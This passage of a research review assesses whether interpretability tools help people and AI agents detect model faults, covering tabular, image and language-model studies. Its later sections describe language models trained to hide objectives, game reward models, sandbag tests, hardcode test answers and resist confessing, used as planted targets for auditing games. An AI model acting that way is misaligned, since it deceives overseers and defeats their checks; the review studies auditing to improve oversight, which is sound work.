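In a live trial, a bad decision can harm people outside the experiment. Withholding an explanation from professionals is easiest to justify when nobody has good evidence that it helps, and when they keep the model's advice, the case record and the freedom to disagree. Withholding the merchant's panel meets this test, since the panel slowed analysts down without any demonstrated benefit. Withholding is much harder to justify if earlier trials have found a benefit, or if the explanation exposes a known fault in the model. The organisation should fix such a fault or warn everyone who uses the model.

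Applicants also keep their legal rights during a trial. If a refused applicant is entitled to an explanation, the company must provide one whichever arm of the trial her case was in. Researchers can still vary what the loan officer sees before deciding, as long as the officer has the information needed to oversee the system properly.

Placebo explanations are harder to defend in live work because they present random or irrelevant features as the model's reasons. The drop in frauds caught with irrelevant features suggests that such explanations may also do harm, so researchers should test them on archived cases. Researchers should also limit deliberately biased advice, like the pneumonia scores in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, to studies where no patient can be harmed.

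Professionals need a real chance to refuse, which is hard to give them when their employer is running the trial. At the job centres, a university council approved the experiment, and all the counsellors attended an information session and agreed to take part. The researchers received no data that could identify the unemployed people, and they presented the results to the centres afterwards. Wan and colleagues describe the counsellors' consent but do not mention seeking consent from the people whose risk was assessed. An ethics committee may waive that consent when the risk is small and asking is impractical, but it should consider those people separately from the professionals. In a trial with more serious consequences, an independent group should also monitor the results and be able to stop the trial early.

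DECIDE-AI, one of two reporting guidelines for medical researchers, was published in 2022 and covers small, early-stage studies of AI decision support in live care. Under this guideline, researchers should report how often people used the system, how often they agreed with it, what errors and harms occurred, and whether users improved with practice. They should also report any changes to the system during the study, with dates and reasons. The emergency-department trial was an early-stage study of this kind, and its figures on declining use are an example of this reporting.

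CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. Under these items, researchers should state which version of the model they used, how they handled its inputs, what it showed to users and how its output contributed to decisions, and should analyse its errors. Better reporting would make live studies easier to compare, but there are few of them. A 2026 review, *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, found that only 8 of 20 studies took place in live or prospective settings, most of them at a single centre.

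Neither guideline requires an advice-only arm, so a trial can follow every item and still not show what the explanation adds.

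## Data scientists and model auditors as the experts

Data scientists and auditors decide whether a fraud model is sound enough to use before a merchant's analysts see its scores. Researchers have built interpretability tools for these experts as well as for analysts. In one way the experts are easier to test than analysts, because the researcher doesn't have to wait for outcomes that may never come. She can build a fault into a model and see whether the experts find it.

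### Charts that data scientists took at face value

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that used census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Five had SHAP charts. The other six had a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a chart can show exactly what each feature contributes. The researchers asked a question about each of six problems and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

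| Problem | Data scientists who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The average age, 38, replaced the real age of a tenth of the high earners | 4 |
| One kind of government job appeared under three names | 1 |
| The data recorded education twice, in two forms | 3 |
| Working hours came in arbitrary bands | 3 |
| A model trained on 1994 data may not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

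A data scientist could recognise the last two problems from general knowledge. The other four were in the data, and the group caught them in only 11 of 44 chances. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One noticed that age 38 seemed to raise income more than any other age, and concluded, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Simulated users that Chen and colleagues later trained detected the same fault every time from SHAP explanations, so the explanations contained enough information to find it. But every participant in the earlier study had a tool, so its results do not show whether the charts helped or hindered them.

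A follow-up survey of 197 data scientists came closer to a controlled test. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to matter most. The rearranged charts lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but did not significantly change how ready they thought it was for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated it ready.

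The model had the same faults in both groups, so the right answer was the same. Neither the real charts nor the nonsensical ones made most people reluctant to release it, partly because few could read the charts. Only 5.6 percent accurately described what the scores meant on the chart for a single prediction, and about half did not understand it at all. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to release the model.

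### Faults that people were not looking for

In Kaur's study, the questions hinted at each problem. An auditor usually has no such hint and may not know what kind of fault to expect.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a model to recognise ten breeds of dog. They pasted each breed onto its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a highway for pugs, so the model could identify the breed from the scenery. Fifty-four people, mostly with some experience of machine learning, played quality testers at a company that sells such models. They saw photographs, the model's labels and a saliency map, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready to sell. The researchers tested three kinds of map. SmoothGrad is the method behind the neurosurgeons' maps, gradient maps show which pixels would change the output most if altered slightly,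 and Integrated Gradients adds up the pixels' effects as a blank image is gradually changed into the photograph.

| Map | Average rating of the sound model | Average rating of the model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

The paper concludes that people failed to identify defective models using the maps and relied mainly on the models' predicted labels. That is a fair summary for models with other faults, such as scrambled training labels, where wrong predictions revealed the fault, but it understates the result for the background fault. With two of the three maps, ratings fell by more than 1.5 points, and most participants said that the map had not highlighted what they expected. With Integrated Gradients, however, they rated the faulty model slightly above the sound one. All participants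 saw maps, so the study has no baseline for comparison.

A later experiment by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, supplied one. The researchers recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, and warned one group but not the other that the model might rely on a spurious cue. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw one of three explanations: SmoothGrad maps, the training examples that had most influenced the model, or scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly an output depends on a user-chosen concept. The table gives the median rating on the same kind of scale.

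| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people given both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV helped modestly, moving the faulty model's median rating from "probably yes" to the middle of the scale without changing the sound model's rating. Training examples made people equally doubtful of both models. People given a warning but no explanation still rated the faulty model 4.

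Adebayo and colleagues trace this to how the methods work. TCAV tests only the concepts someone thinks to test. A saliency map can expose reliance on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, but only if the auditor views the map for the diagnosis the model has linked to the tag, on an image that contains it. Even then the map could mislead her, because on hand X-rays the maps also highlighted the tag for a model that did not rely on it. These explanations are therefore better suited to checking problems an auditor already suspects than to finding new ones.

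### Does experience help?

Kaur's survey suggests that experienced data scientists are harder to mislead. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found that such experts can also be quick to dismiss a useful tool. The study compared 12 experts and 11 novices as they used SHAP to explore data on *Titanic* passengers. The novices built their whole analysis around SHAP's charts and went back to them before answering questions. The experts started from their own hypotheses, skimmed the charts and often wrote code to check things another way. Several blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model, and took them as a reason to ignore the tool. Only two recognised that SHAP was revealing those oddities.

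Novices correctly answered an average of 80.9 percent of ten questions about the model, and experts 74.2 percent. The groups were small and the gap is less than one standard error, so it is not evidence that novices do better. All participants, including the experts, were between 21 and 30. The researchers did not plant a fault in the model, so the study describes how the two groups work but does not show which group would have caught a bad model.

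Naqvi and colleagues first advertised on public forums and got 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. In the interviews, most of these people knew much less than expected from their scores and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded that round and recruited through universities, industry groups and personal contacts instead. Any online study that uses a test to identify experts now faces the same risk.

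### Hidden objectives in language models

Auditing a language model is a larger task than checking a table of census records, because the model can produce almost any text and can be trained to conceal what it does. "Auditing language models for hidden objectives" (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game. One team trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, tried to find it by questioning the model, examining its internal activity and searching its training data.

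Three of the four teams succeeded. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. Data access therefore accounts for the whole difference in outcomes. Interpretability tools may have helped the successful teams, but four results are too few to tell how much. To find out, researchers would have to give several teams the same data and model, but give only half of them interpretability tools, with the other half serving as the equivalent of an advice-only arm.

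Auditing games are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer cannot play again. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The game had ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often any method works. Several interpretability methods looked promising only after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were underperforming. The paper rightly does not count this as detection, for much the same reason that a warning mattered so much in the experiment with dogs.

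### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent can repeat an audit thousands of times without carrying over the answers from earlier rounds. Developers may also use such agents for real audits, so the agent is not merely a stand-in for a person, as a simulated user is. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

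With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tools did not use the model's internals. In one, a second AI wrote up to 100 varied openings of a text and the model under audit continued them outside its usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. Another made the model write the user's side of the conversation, which raised it to 53.2 percent. The second tool worked well on a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The model invented users who said they worked there, and the agent followed up on that clue.

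Five further tools read or altered the model's internal activity. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confessing | Change in success with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Milder | About 0 |
| Documents describing the behaviour | Stronger | −3.5 points |
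| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Across all four kinds of model, the average gain is about zero, largely because of one tool. That tool pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, which made the model report faults it did not have, and success fell to 22.3 percent. The other four tools raised success by about 3 points on average over chat alone.

The comparison also favours the tools that work from outside the model. A helper AI ran these tools on many fresh prompts, and without it they did no better than chat (34.5 to 35.0 percent). Most of the internal tools returned readings from a fixed set of 50 prompts. Part of the difference may therefore come from how well the researchers set up each tool.

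### When a tool works but the auditor doesn't benefit

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked separately whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check did not help the agent, a difference the paper calls the tool-to-agent gap.

One of the tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features and labels each in words. One audited model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, a strong clue, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model was biased against AI regulation. In that case, features related to regulation led the agent to ask about policy, and it succeeded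 in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. With each of two tools that did not use the model's internal activity, it succeeded in 15.

The agent often failed to use the tools it had. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the simple text-completion tool, the agent never tried it. Summaries of earlier test conversations sometimes distracted the agent, which then asked the model fewer questions, pursued the summaries' themes and missed behaviours it would normally have found. Clinicians also failed to use the information they had, following the biased pneumonia model even when heat maps showed its fault.

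Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model and is now well behind the best, so a stronger agent might make better use of the same clues. But Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested stronger agents on a different task in *Would this change your answer?*, and the tools still did not help.

### What the model reveals if someone asks

An interpretability tool can also get credit for information the auditor could have had by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate the tool's contribution from that of the model's own explanations. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to state their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false rule based on other facts, and some were not trained to explain themselves. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions,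 with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

When the models' explanations of their decisions were truthful, prompting for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the explanations were missing or false, gradient-based feature attributions raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders and two other kinds of internal tool gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradients tracked which facts drove the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which facts were present in the text.

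They also derived a limit on what any tool can add. Let *D* be the decisions the auditor has seen, *V* the model's own explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's answer to it. If *A* is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the listed information, then

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) ).

The term *I* measures, in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats), how much the tool's output tells someone about the answer when they already have all the other information. If the tool adds 0.005 nats, it can raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. If it only repeats information already in the model's output, the limit is zero. The limit applies only to an ideal reasoner, as in the calculation by Guo and colleagues.

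### Planted faults and natural ones

Most of this evidence comes from faults that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small part of its internal activity in ways that tools can detect, whereas a fault that emerges from ordinary training may be spread more widely. The details of the training also matter, so a researcher could make auditing look easy or hard by choosing how to plant the fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied models with planted clinical biases and found a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model stated its bias and how often an AI auditor found it through conversation alone.

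The usual defense of planted faults is that only they have a known answer. If an auditor reports nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether she missed something. Zhong and colleagues add that failure on planted faults is still informative, because tools that do poorly on simple rules are unlikely to work on harder problems. But if planted faults are easier, a tool that succeeds on them may still fail in practice. Planted faults are also not always easier to find. The models in *AuditBench* were trained not to disclose their faults, while an accidental fault may be obvious to anyone who asks the right question.

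Karvonen and colleagues found a way to get known answers about natural behaviour. Their system searches a model's responses, mostly to real users' messages, for odd behaviour, then changes the message and measures whether the behaviour disappears. For example, one model misdescribed the range of a small function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had caused most of the errors.

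An AI predictor then read the original exchange and judged whether a given change would alter the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders and two tools that describe internal activity in words did not improve its predictions over reading the exchange alone. This was true for predictors from three companies, including Claude Opus 4.8. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the changes that mattered. The tools changed some predictions, but helped about as often as they misled.

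All three tools had helped in earlier audits of planted faults, so the contrast supports the worry that those results don't carry over, but it doesn't prove this because the task changed along with the faults. Predicting the effect of an edit is a proxy task, and an auditor with access to the model could make the edit and check the result. An auditor searching for an unknown problem needs ideas about what to test, and a tool could supply those without predicting anything. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also reports that current internal tools bring AI auditors no clear gains, but it cites work led by Karvonen and so adds no separate evidence.

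### From finding a fault to deciding on release

To inform a release decision, an auditor must be able to pass sound models as well as find faults. All 56 models in *AuditBench* had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a serious fault, and an auditor detects 58 percent of those but also objects to 10 percent of the sound ones. She would raise 29 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A developer who learned that about three in four alarms were false might soon stop acting on them.

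The dog-breed experiments included sound models and asked about release, but the participants were role-playing and the models were simple. The experiments with language models measured whether auditors could identify a behaviour or predict an answer, but didn't ask them to decide what to do about it. To test whether interpretability evidence improves release decisions, a developer could give two groups of reviewers the same test results for a mix of sound and deliberately flawed models, and give one group the interpretability findings as well. The developer could then compare how many flawed models each group released and how many sound ones it held back.
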